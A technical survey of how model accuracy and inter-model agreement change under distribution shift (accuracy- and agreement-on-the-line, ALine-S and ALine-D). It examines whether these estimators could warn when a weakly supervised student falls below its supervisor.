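On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, no line usefully predicts a model's accuracy at the new hospital from its accuracy at the old ones. Models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. *R*² was 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the scatter. For models pretrained on ImageNet, *R*² was only 0.05. Miller and colleagues got a much better fit by varying the colours of the training slides to imitate other hospitals' stains. *R*² rose to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over ten runs. However, all of these models were quite accurate on the old data, and the trend might not hold for weaker ones.

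The fit may be poor partly because the new hospital's 85,054 test images are patches cut from just ten slides, which makes them equivalent to far fewer independent examples. The fit also became much worse when Miller and colleagues built CIFAR test sets out of altered copies of a few original images.

A flawed test on the old data can also hide the relationship. An early version of iWildCam split photographs at random between training and testing, so frames from the same burst ended up in both. Pretrained models had similarly high accuracy on the old data, but their accuracy on the new cameras varied widely. Someone comparing a student with its supervisor should therefore keep near-copies of the training examples out of the old test set.

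### Two explanations for the line

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a very simple case. There are two classes, and each example consists of *d* numbers. The numbers vary around a mean of μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a push of size β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. A linear classifier, with weights θ scaled to length 1, is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ) on the old data. Putting in the shifted mean and standard deviation gives:

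**probit new accuracy = (α/γ) × probit old accuracy + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ**

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, and the second is the model's residual. A model that learned only from old data has no information about Δ, so θ·Δ is typically around 1/√*d*. If β/γσ is 0.5, the typical residual is 0.16 with 10 dimensions and 0.0016 with 100,000. A model whose pretraining data resembled the new source could be aligned with Δ, which would put it above the line.

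The derivation requires the data's spread to change by the same factor in every direction. Adding equal noise to every pixel violates this condition, because photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. On CIFAR-10 with such noise, *R*² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues added noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs, *R*² rose to 0.93. This is decent support for the theory, but the theory covers only linear classifiers with two classes, and its line has no intercept, while the fitted lines do.

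Mania and Sra observe that a less accurate model is rarely right where a more accurate one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of the examples for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of the pairs. They prove that if such cases are rare enough and the shift is moderate, the models' accuracies on the old and new data must lie near a line. To measure the shift, they take three models at a time and group the examples by which of the three are right. Each group's share of the examples in ImageNet-V2 was between 0.69 and 1.38 times its share in ImageNet, give or take less than a percentage point.

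Their measurements give a rough rule for a student and its supervisor. Let *a* be the share of old examples that only the student gets right, and *b* the share that only the supervisor gets right. The student's lead is then *a* − *b*. If a shift can shrink *a* to 0.69*a* and raise *b* to 1.38*b*, the lead can turn negative only when *b* is more than half of *a* (ignoring the small extra allowance). By this rule, the student in the earlier example could lose its 120-to-80 lead, because 80 is more than half of 120.

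Mania and Sra construct a case where two models swap order. The models have accuracies of 60% and 70% and make their mistakes independently, so only the weaker one is right on 18% of the examples and only the stronger one on 28%. A shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 can raise the weaker model's accuracy to 64.6% and lower the stronger model's to 57.3%.

If the student is right on everything its supervisor gets right, both before and after the shift, its accuracy can't fall below the supervisor's, however irregularly accuracies change. For example, three models nested in this way with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on old data could score 50%, 90% and 90% on new data. Those points are far from a line, but no model falls below one it beat on old data. Mania and Sra don't know why models' correct predictions overlap so much, and they didn't study models trained on one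 another's labels.

### The condition for a reversal

Each model's new accuracy can be written as

**probit new accuracy = slope × probit old accuracy + intercept + residual**

Subtracting the supervisor's equation from the student's removes the intercept. With the *probit lead* defined as the student's probit accuracy minus the supervisor's, the student falls below when

**slope × probit lead on old data + student's residual − supervisor's residual < 0**

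Baek and colleagues' fitted line for CIFAR-10.2 has a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. If the student scores 95% on old data and the supervisor 90%, their probits are 1.645 and 1.282. The line then predicts probits of 0.976 and 0.697 on new data, or accuracies of about 83.6% and 75.7%. The student's probit lead shrinks from 0.363 to 0.279, but its accuracy lead grows from 5 points to nearly 8. If both residuals are zero, whichever model is more accurate on old data will also be more accurate on new data.

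The order can reverse in three ways. First, the line can slope downward, so that models that are better on old data are worse on new data. None of the eight slopes above was negative, though Baek and colleagues mention reports of negative correlations elsewhere.

The student and its supervisor can also follow different lines, which is a serious possibility when the supervisor is a person. Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and its newly collected versions, while models' accuracy drops. Suppose that a person scores 94% on both and a student scores 97% on the old pictures. The CIFAR-10.2 line for models predicts that the student will score 87.6% on the new ones, more than six points below its supervisor.

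Finally, the residuals can cancel the lead. Suppose that they are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Their difference then has standard deviation *s*√2, and

**chance of reversal = Φ(−slope × probit lead ÷ (s√2))**

With a slope of 0.8, the chances are:

| Probit lead on old data | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (such as 85% against 81.2%) | 4.5% | 20% | 34% | 39% |
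| 0.36 (such as 95% against 90%) | under 0.1% | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Near 80% accuracy, a residual of 0.05 on the probit scale corresponds to about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and a residual of 0.3 to about 8. A student with a probit lead of 0.15 on the old data will therefore probably stay ahead on the new data if models follow the line closely. If they scatter widely, that lead predicts the order on the new data only slightly better than chance.

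The table assumes independent residuals, which is probably wrong for a student that learned from its supervisor's answers, because shared mistakes would push both residuals in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the 39% in the table falls to 34%, and the 4.5% falls to 0.8%. But if weak labels tend to leave students below the line, their average residual is negative. A student with a probit lead of 0.15 on the old data has an even chance of falling below its supervisor if its expected residual is 0.12 lower than the supervisor's, whatever the spread of the residuals.

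### Why a high *R*² doesn't order two close models

It's tempting to take an *R*² of 0.99 as a sign that the order of any two models is safe. But *R*² compares the residuals with the spread of all the models in the plot, and a few very bad models will increase that spread a great deal. If *V* is the variance of the probit accuracies on old data,

***R*² = slope² × V ÷ (slope² × V + s²)**

Suppose that the slope is 0.8 and the probit accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8, so that about two-thirds of the models score between, say, 42% and 92%. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05, *R*² is 0.994. Yet two of these models with accuracies of 85.0% and 84.3% differ by only 0.03 on the probit scale and have a 37% chance of swapping order on the new data. If the plot contained only models about this similar, with probit accuracies that had a standard deviation of 0.05, *R*² would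 fall to 0.39, even though the models followed the line as closely as before.

An *R*² of 0.95, Baek and colleagues' threshold for a strong correlation, is even less reassuring. With the same wide range of models, it corresponds to residuals of about 0.15, and a student with a probit lead of 0.15 would have a 28% chance of falling below its supervisor.

Miller and colleagues propose a stricter standard, conjecturing that on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, models trained in the usual way on the old source stay within one percentage point of the fitted curve. If so, two such models can't swap order when their predicted new accuracies differ by more than two points. If the same limit held for CIFAR-10.2, a lead of about 1.5 points on old data would be enough to preserve the order near 90% accuracy. Smaller leads would still leave the order uncertain.

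In practice, models with similar accuracy on old data can differ more on shifted data. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared 3,000 vision transformers, 1,000 from each of three size classes. Within a size class, the range of ImageNet accuracies averaged 1.39 points. On shifted data, the range averaged 3.80 points and reached 11.85. The models with the best ImageNet accuracy for their size were generally not the best after a shift.

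These are gaps between the best and worst of a thousand models, so a typical pair would differ by less. But some of the differences were not random. In the middle size class, models that represented each piece of an image with 320 numbers were mostly in a lower-accuracy cluster on shifted data, while those using 384 or 448 tended to be in a higher one. A student is usually larger than its supervisor, so a pattern like this would favor the student.

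### Whether student and supervisor share a line

The condition above assumes one line for both models, but a student and its supervisor often have very different training histories. Research on *effective robustness* deals with this problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) introduced the term for a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts, which is the residual expressed in accuracy. Among the more accurate ImageNet models, those above the line were mainly ones trained on far more data than the standard training set, but not all models trained on extra data were above it.

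Which models appear robust also depends on the choice of old data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. Each group formed its own line. The YFCC models' line was mostly higher when ImageNet was the old test set, and the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher when the old test set was made from YFCC. A model scores poorly on an old test set unlike its training data, so its accuracy on the new data looks better than expected.

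Shi and colleagues' solution is to use both test sets and fit a plane instead of a line. They use the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches accuracy much as the probit does. For two models on the same plane, subtraction gives

**logit lead on new data = w₁ × logit lead on first old set + w₂ × logit lead on second old set**

where *w₁* and *w₂* are the plane's two slopes. A student can now fall below its supervisor without any residual. If both weights are 0.5, and the student is 0.3 ahead on the first set but 0.4 behind on the second, its predicted lead is −0.05. Someone who tested only on the first set would see a comfortable lead.

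Adding a second test set can greatly improve the prediction. Shi and colleagues pooled ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned pictures, and models trained on mixtures of the two. They then predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains altered renditions of ImageNet's objects. A line, which uses one test set, had an *R*² of 0.216 and an average error of 9.23 points. A plane, which uses both, had an *R*² of 0.982 and an average error of 1.32 points.

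The gain was much smaller for models that Shi and colleagues trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, which are the closest to a strong student. Over four shifts, their average error fell only from 3.57 to 3.27 points. The method also requires a labelled test set for each training source, and the pretraining data of large models are often private. It is even harder to apply after a labelling shift, because the student has trained on the new source and a test set for that source would need the missing labels.

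Pretraining alone doesn't always move a model to another line. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the line of models trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on iWildCam followed a different one. They also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. They trained only its final layer, as Jeon and colleagues did with their students in RAVEN. CLIP was above the line on CIFAR-10.2 but close to the line on FMoW, possibly because its pretraining images included many everyday objects but few satellite views.

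Much less is known about the effect of weak labels. The closest cases in this work are three *self-trained* models, which learned from CIFAR-10's correct labels and many unlabeled pictures. One was exactly on the CIFAR-10.2 line. The other two, trained by a different method, were below the line on CIFAR-10.2 and above it on CIFAR-10.1. These two were also the most accurate models in the comparison, so the line itself may have been slightly off at high accuracy. Unlike all three, a weak-to-strong student learns only from its supervisor's labels. That the student and supervisor fall on the same line is therefore an assumption to check for each pair.

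## Estimating the order from unlabeled agreement

Miller and colleagues needed correct labels for the new data to draw their accuracy lines. Someone running an alarm doesn't have those labels, but can measure how often models agree without them. Baek and colleagues found that, among neural networks, agreement often follows nearly the same line as accuracy, so one can fit the line to agreement and then use it to estimate accuracy. Of the two estimators they built this way, only ALine-D can warn that a particular pair of models has swapped order. A little algebra turns it into a prediction of the student's lead, but its typical errors are mostly at least as large as the leads it would have to detect.

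### Agreement on the line

Take a pool of models that all trained on the old source, and measure each pair's agreement on old and on new examples. Each pair then becomes a point on a graph with probit axes. Baek and colleagues plotted such graphs for hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. They observed three regularities, which together make up *agreement on the line*:

- When accuracy lies close to a line (an *R*² of at least 0.95), agreement does too.
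- The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When accuracy is scattered (an *R*² of 0.75 or less), agreement is similarly scattered.

The table shows both lines for their eight main shifts, with 50 networks for ImageNet-V2 and at least 150 for each of the others.

| New data | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | *R*²: accuracy | *R*²: agreement |
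|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
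| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

To check whether the slopes differ by more than chance, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each of the six strong shifts and compared the slopes in each subset. The difference was statistically significant only on CIFAR-10.2. A slope estimated from ten models is rather noisy, so this test could easily miss a small difference.

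The match isn't mathematically guaranteed. A model's agreement with a perfect classifier would equal its accuracy, but pairs of quite inaccurate networks also follow the line. Earlier work had found that two training runs of the same network agree about as often as they are right if they are *calibrated* together, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Most of the pairs here have different designs, and their agreement doesn't equal their accuracy on either old or new data, but the two change in the same way. Agreement can also be informative where calibration fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict performance on new data, reports rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 for plain agreement on two shifts with poor calibration. The correlation was higher on the shift with worse calibration.

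The matching slopes seem to be specific to neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, other kinds of model, such as random forests, followed the same accuracy line as the networks. Agreement within each family often followed a line too, but with a different slope and intercept. None of this evidence involves agreement between people and networks, which matters if the supervisor is a person. Evidence on language is also limited. Among 99 question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews, a version of agreement based on overlapping words had an *R*² of 0.94.

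### ALine-S: one curve for every model

The simpler estimator, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Score every model in the pool on old data with correct labels.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair on old and on new data.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line by least squares, which gives a slope *a* and an intercept *b*.
4. Put each model's old accuracy through that line:

**estimated new accuracy = Φ(*a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*)**

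Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the intercept −0.3, and the student scores 85% on old data and its supervisor 80%. The probits of these accuracies are 1.036 and 0.842. The line maps them to 0.633 and 0.457, or accuracies of about 74% and 68%.

ALine-S can't be used as an alarm because it applies the same curve to every model, and the curve rises whenever *a* is positive. Whichever model was ahead on old data therefore stays ahead in the estimates. A negative slope would reverse every pair in the pool, which wouldn't help identify one student that has fallen behind. ALine-S sets both residuals in the earlier reversal condition to zero. It can estimate how far accuracy has fallen in general, and how much a lead has changed if both models are on the line, but the reversals an alarm has to catch come mostly from models off the line.

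### ALine-D: using each model's own agreements

ALine-D uses the same measurements, but keeps the new agreements of each model separate instead of using them only to fit the line. If two models are on the line, the average of their probit accuracies on new data equals *a* times the average on old data, plus *b*. Their own agreement also gives a value for *b*, namely their new probit agreement minus *a* times their old one. Substituting that value gives one equation for each pair:

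**average new probit accuracy = new probit agreement + *a* × (average old probit accuracy − old probit agreement)**

Everything on the right side can be measured without new labels. The left side contains two unknowns, the new accuracies of the two models, so a student and one supervisor give only one equation for two unknowns. A third model adds one unknown and two equations, which makes the system solvable, so ALine-D needs at least three models. With more than three, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D estimates the accuracies by least squares.

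Baek and colleagues compared both estimators with the true accuracies. These are their mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| New data | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered saturation | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| FMoW | 1.44 | 1.30 |
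| RxRx1 (cell images from new experimental batches) | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 6.01 | 4.95 |

Where the linear correlations are strong, ALine-D's estimates were off by 0.3 to 4 points, and on Camelyon17 and iWildCam by about 5. The comparison with ALine-S is more relevant to an alarm, because ALine-S ignores residuals and any improvement in ALine-D must come from the information in a model's own agreements. Using that information lowered the average error by about a third on Camelyon17, where models are widely scattered, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2.

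The improvement on Camelyon17 may not be reliable. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested both estimators on a different pool of networks. ALine-D, which uses each model's own agreements, was slightly worse than ALine-S on Camelyon17, with an error of 13.46 points compared with 12.88. It was better on iWildCam, with an error of 2.82 points compared with 3.53.

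Kim and colleagues also made the lines much stronger by adjusting the networks to the unlabeled new images during processing. With one such method, ALine-D's error on Camelyon17 fell to 2.27 points. But the adjustment changes the models, so the order of the student and supervisor afterwards may differ from their original order.

### Deriving the student's predicted lead

ALine-D estimates accuracies, and an alarm needs the difference between two of them. That difference has a simple formula. Let *s*, *w* and *t* be the unknown new probit accuracies of the student S, the supervisor W and a *reference model* T, with *s₀*, *w₀* and *t₀* for their probit accuracies on old data. Let *A* be a pair's probit agreement on new data and *A₀* its probit agreement on old data. The equations for the two pairs that include T are:

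**½(*s* + *t*) = *A*(S,T) + *a*[½(*s₀* + *t₀*) − *A₀*(S,T)]**

**½(*w* + *t*) = *A*(W,T) + *a*[½(*w₀* + *t₀*) − *A₀*(W,T)]**

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one removes both of T's accuracies. Doubling the result gives

***s* − *w* = *a*(*s₀* − *w₀*) + 2{[*A*(S,T) − *A*(W,T)] − *a*[*A₀*(S,T) − *A₀*(W,T)]}**

The *a*(*s₀* − *w₀*) term is the lead, in probits, that ALine-S would predict. The correction in braces measures how much the student's agreement with T has changed compared with the supervisor's, after allowing for the change that the line predicts.

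Here is the formula applied to the student and supervisor from the ALine-S example, again with a slope of 0.9:

| | Student | Supervisor | Difference in probits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old data | 85% | 80% | +0.195 |
| Agreement with T on old data | 82% | 80% | +0.074 |
| Agreement with T on new data | 66% | 70% | −0.112 |

The predicted lead is 0.9 × 0.195 + 2 × (−0.112 − 0.9 × 0.074) = 0.175 − 0.357, or about −0.18, which is a warning. Near 70% accuracy, this means the student is roughly six points below its supervisor, although it was five points ahead on old data and ALine-S predicted that it would stay ahead.

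A smaller drop in the student's agreement with T would also trigger a warning. If the supervisor's new agreement with T stays at 70%, the predicted lead becomes negative once the student's falls below about 69.3%. A one-point error in the 66% would move the predicted lead by about 0.055 probits, or two points of accuracy, because the formula doubles the agreement terms.

The formula doesn't include the intercept *b*, and the slope *a* may have little effect on the prediction. In the example, a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.9 gives a predicted lead of −0.19. Changing *a* alters the prediction in proportion to the old lead minus twice the old gap in agreement, and those two quantities are nearly equal here.

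For a larger pool, ALine-D's least-squares solution for the lead is exactly the average of the formula above over all the reference models. The agreement between student and supervisor affects the prediction only through its small part in fitting the slope, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the other models.

All of this follows from the published algorithm, but it has not been tested as a way to warn that a model will fall below its supervisors. Baek and colleagues report how close ALine-D's estimates came to each model's accuracy, but not how often the estimates ranked two particular models correctly.

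### What a reference model can reveal

The formula is easier to understand on a task with two possible answers. Whenever the student and supervisor differ there, T has to give the answer of one or the other. Suppose that student and supervisor agree on 84% of old examples and 74% of new ones, which is consistent with the agreements above. For every 1,000 examples, the counts are:

| | Old data | New data |
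|---|---|---|
| Student and supervisor differ | 160 | 260 |
| T gives the student's answer | 90 | 110 |
| T gives the supervisor's answer | 70 | 150 |
| Student is right | 105 | unknown |
| Supervisor is right | 55 | unknown |

T agreed with the student more often than with the supervisor on old data, where the student was right more often, but it agrees with the supervisor more often on new data. Under ALine-D, this change counts as evidence that the student has got worse.

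But T can be wrong. Suppose the student is right on 150 of the 260 new examples and the supervisor on the other 110, so the student leads by four points. If T is right on 90 of the 150 and on 90 of the 110, it gives the student's answer 110 times and the supervisor's 150 times, as in the table. The predicted six-point deficit would then be a false alarm. This could happen if T and the supervisor were both small models that made similar mistakes on the new data and the student had learned to avoid them.

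Li and Cai prove a related limit for squared error. Disagreements among several supervisors show how their errors differ, but not what error they share. When only the student disagrees with the supervisor and the reference models, unlabeled agreement can't show whether the others are correct or all make the same mistake.

ALine-D partly protects against shared mistakes because it subtracts the gap in agreement on old data. If T has always shared many of the supervisor's mistakes, the old agreements already reflect that, and much of the effect cancels. The estimate can still be distorted if their tendency to share mistakes grows with the shift. This is a particular concern after a labelling shift, because the student has trained on the new source and the other models haven't, so improvement may move its answers there away from theirs.

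The doubling in ALine-D's formula also rests on an implicit assumption that a pair's residual on the agreement line is the average of the two models' residuals on the accuracy line. If the student's accuracy falls below the accuracy line by some amount in probits, its agreement with T should fall by half as much, and doubling restores the full amount.

How reasonable is this? Suppose that there are two possible answers, that the student and T have the same accuracy on new data and make their mistakes independently, and that the student's accuracy then drops slightly. ALine-D would recover the following share of the drop:

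| Accuracy of student and T | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drop recovered | 107% | 94% | 71% | 39% |

The rule works quite well for accurate models but understates a drop when the models are close to guessing. At 50% accuracy, T's answers would not help identify which of the others is right. Real networks share mistakes, so the figures for an actual pool could be rather different.

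### Why the two lines might match

Theory offers some support for matching slopes, but less for matching intercepts. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-layer network that predicts a number instead of a class. The first layer has random weights, and only the second is trained. The inputs are normally distributed, and the shift changes how much they vary in each direction. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' predictions.

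Let *n* be the number of training examples and *N* the width of the first layer, with *N* greater than *n*. When both are very large and training has no penalty on large weights, disagreement depends on the width only through the quantity *q* = *n*/(*N* − *n*):

**old disagreement = *c₀q* + *k₀***

**new disagreement = *c₁q* + *k₁***

The constants *c* and *k* depend on the data and the shift but not on the width. Eliminating *q* gives

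**new disagreement = (*c₁*/*c₀*) × old disagreement + *k₁* − (*c₁*/*c₀*)*k₀***

So networks of different widths fall on a line with slope *c₁*/*c₀*. Lee and colleagues show that, if the shift changes only the inputs, prediction error follows a line with the same slope but possibly a different intercept. Baek and colleagues found nearly equal intercepts in practice, but a difference wouldn't matter for the student's lead, since the intercept cancels.

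The result depends on conditions that are relevant to weak-to-strong training. The two networks must have different random weights in the first layer. If they share those weights and differ only in their training examples, the line disappears. It also disappears when the networks have fewer features than training examples, and a penalty on large weights makes it only approximate. Large pretrained models seem to behave similarly. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that fine-tuned copies of one model reliably had matching lines only when their final layers started from different random weights.

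Experiments by Lee and colleagues also show how agreement could mislead. They trained these simple networks on sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 and a small version of ImageNet, then tested them on shifted images. Disagreement followed a line on all three datasets, but error showed no clear line on the last two, which they attribute to a change in the relationship between images and correct labels. Disagreement can't reveal such a change because it is measured without the labels. On Camelyon17, however, Baek and colleagues had found agreement about as scattered as accuracy, so whether agreement can show that accuracy doesn't follow a line may depend on the type of model. Kim and colleagues point out that there has been comparatively little theoretical work on why the two lines appear together.

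### Estimation errors and the leads to be detected

An alarm based on ALine-D would have to detect leads like those Jeon and colleagues measured, most of which were small. The table compares some of these leads with the mean errors Baek and colleagues reported for ALine-D, all in percentage points. The last two columns give the chance that the predicted lead would have the right sign, assuming that ALine-D's errors are normally distributed around zero and are either independent between student and supervisor or have a correlation of 0.8.

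| Dataset and supervisors | Average lead | ALine-D's mean error | Right sign, independent errors | Right sign, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | −0.50 | 1.30 | 59% | 69% |
| Camelyon17 | +0.93 | 5.47 | 54% | 58% |
| iWildCam | +2.99 | 4.95 | 63% | 78% |
| iWildCam, supervisors trained on different cameras | −5.39 | 4.95 | 73% | 92% |

The error is larger than the lead in the first three rows and nearly as large in the fourth. On FMoW, agreement follows a very strong line and the estimates are good, but a half-point lead is too small for them to detect reliably. On Camelyon17, the sign of the prediction would be hardly more reliable than a coin toss, and the larger errors that Kim and colleagues found there would make it less reliable. The iWildCam students that fell more than five points behind are the most promising case, but it is hard to trust an estimate for a dataset where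 neither accuracy nor agreement follows a strong line.

This comparison is rough because the errors and leads come from different models and different data. Baek and colleagues used networks trained on correct labels from the old source. Their pools for these datasets included AlexNet, the supervisor in the table, but no DINO student. Jeon and colleagues trained their students on weak labels from the new source, and the errors for such students could well be larger.

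On the other hand, the correlation between the two errors could be high. If ALine-D overestimates both models by five points, the predicted lead is exactly right. Something close to this must have happened on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line is higher than the accuracy line. For the earlier example of a student with 95% accuracy on old data and a supervisor with 90%, the two lines give:

| | Student | Supervisor | Lead |
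|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy line | 83.6% | 75.7% | 7.8 |
| Agreement line | 87.6% | 80.2% | 7.4 |

The agreement line overestimates each model's accuracy by at least four points but underestimates the lead by only about half a point. So ALine-D may be much better at ordering models than its mean error of 3.93 on CIFAR-10.2 suggests. The remaining errors in the lead come from the models' separate residuals, whose size can't be determined from the published averages. Measuring these errors would require comparing ALine-D's predicted leads with the true ones for each pair of models.

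### The missing test on weakly supervised students

No published study seems to have tested either estimator on students trained by weak supervisors. Jeon and colleagues measured how students and supervisors perform after a shift but didn't try to predict it from agreement. Baek and colleagues used agreement to predict performance after a shift, but their models had never learned from one another.

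The nearest test is in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), which uses the *representations* inside the student and the supervisor to predict how well the student will do. Representations are the numbers a model converts each input into before giving an answer. The measure needs no correct labels for the task. It is based on patterns that the student's representations capture well and the supervisor's don't. The supervisor makes errors on these patterns because it can't represent them, and the student can represent them well enough to learn the errors. The more of these patterns there are, the further the student should end up from what it would have learned with correct labels.

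This measure correlated strongly with students' performance in experiments with 150 small transformers on molecular data and 52 language models on five text tasks, which shows that unlabeled inputs can contain useful information about weakly supervised students. But Xue and colleagues predicted how performance varies between pairs of models, not whether a student did better or worse than its supervisor. Their training and test data also came from the same distribution.

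One reason to test weakly supervised students separately is that their training labels contain many mistakes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the task) can make the accuracy line slope downwards, so that models more accurate on old data do worse on new data. If weak labels had this effect on students, a line fitted to reference models trained on correct labels would have the wrong slope for them. The old lead would then count in the student's favor when it should count against it, and a warning would depend entirely on the correction from the reference models.

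## Choosing the models whose agreement is measured

ALine-D's predicted lead comes almost entirely from the reference models, so one set of references can produce a warning where another produces none. A good reference model makes mistakes that are largely unrelated to those of the student and the supervisor, but follows the same line as they do. It's hard to get both, because training a model very differently makes it less likely to share their mistakes but also less likely to share their line.

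### Retrained copies of one model

The cheapest pool consists of one model trained several times. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained image classifiers that differed only in details such as their starting weights or the order of their data. Two copies that are each wrong on 34% of examples could disagree on anything from 0% to 68% of them. In practice, copies disagreed about as often as they were wrong. These are the results for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures:

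| Difference between the copies | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the copies are calibrated as a group, two copies disagree, on average, as often as one copy is wrong. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, a share *q* of the copies answers yes on each of a set of examples. Calibration means that yes is the right answer to a share *q* of these examples. Two copies picked at random disagree with probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, or 2*q*(1 − *q*). A single copy picked at random is wrong with the same probability, because the correct answer is yes with probability *q*, just as another copy's answer would be.

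If this held after a shift, an alarm would only require retraining the student and the supervisor once each. The model that agreed less with its retrained copy would be the less accurate one.

But a shift can destroy calibration, and checking calibration requires the missing labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was worse still on a test set that included shrunken ImageNet pictures. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that the equality can survive a shift. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. The equality approximately held except from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches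 to photographs.

Fitting a line is much safer than using agreement itself as the estimate of accuracy. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimates that used agreement directly were off by 17% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and by 141% on FMoW's satellite images, while those from ALine-D, which fits a line, were off by 2% and 14%.

### Students that learned the same mistakes

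Weakly supervised students break the calibration condition because training pushes them towards their supervisor's answers, so at best they are calibrated to those answers instead of to the truth. The proof still works with the supervisor's label in place of the correct one, but it then shows that students disagree with each other as often as they disagree with their supervisor. Their agreement therefore measures how well they have learned the supervisor's labels, including the incorrect ones.

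Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and two students agree with it, and with each other, on 90%. Each student's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, because it differs from the supervisor on only 10% of the questions. Treating the 90% agreement as accuracy would overestimate both students and put them far ahead of the supervisor.

Students pick up many of their supervisors' mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to supervise three models of 7 to 9 billion on 15 tasks. They looked at test examples that the supervisor got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger models got 28.1% of these examples wrong.

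After a labelling shift, subtracting agreement on old data doesn't solve this problem, because two students trained on the same faulty labels for the new source will agree more on that source than their accuracy warrants. If one is the reference model for the other, the other's predicted lead over its supervisors will be too high and could hide a reversal.

### Making fine-tuned copies differ

Large pretrained models usually receive only light training on a new task, so copies of the same model end up very similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* compares three ways of making the copies differ: starting the final layer from random weights, shuffling the training examples, and giving each copy its own random tenth of the examples. For the image tasks, the researchers trained only a final layer on top of CLIP. For the text tasks, they fine-tuned all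 the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. The table shows ALine-D's mean error as a percentage of the true score.

| New data | Random final layer | Shuffled data | Different subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-10 pictures | 14.64 | 37.01 | 35.85 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |

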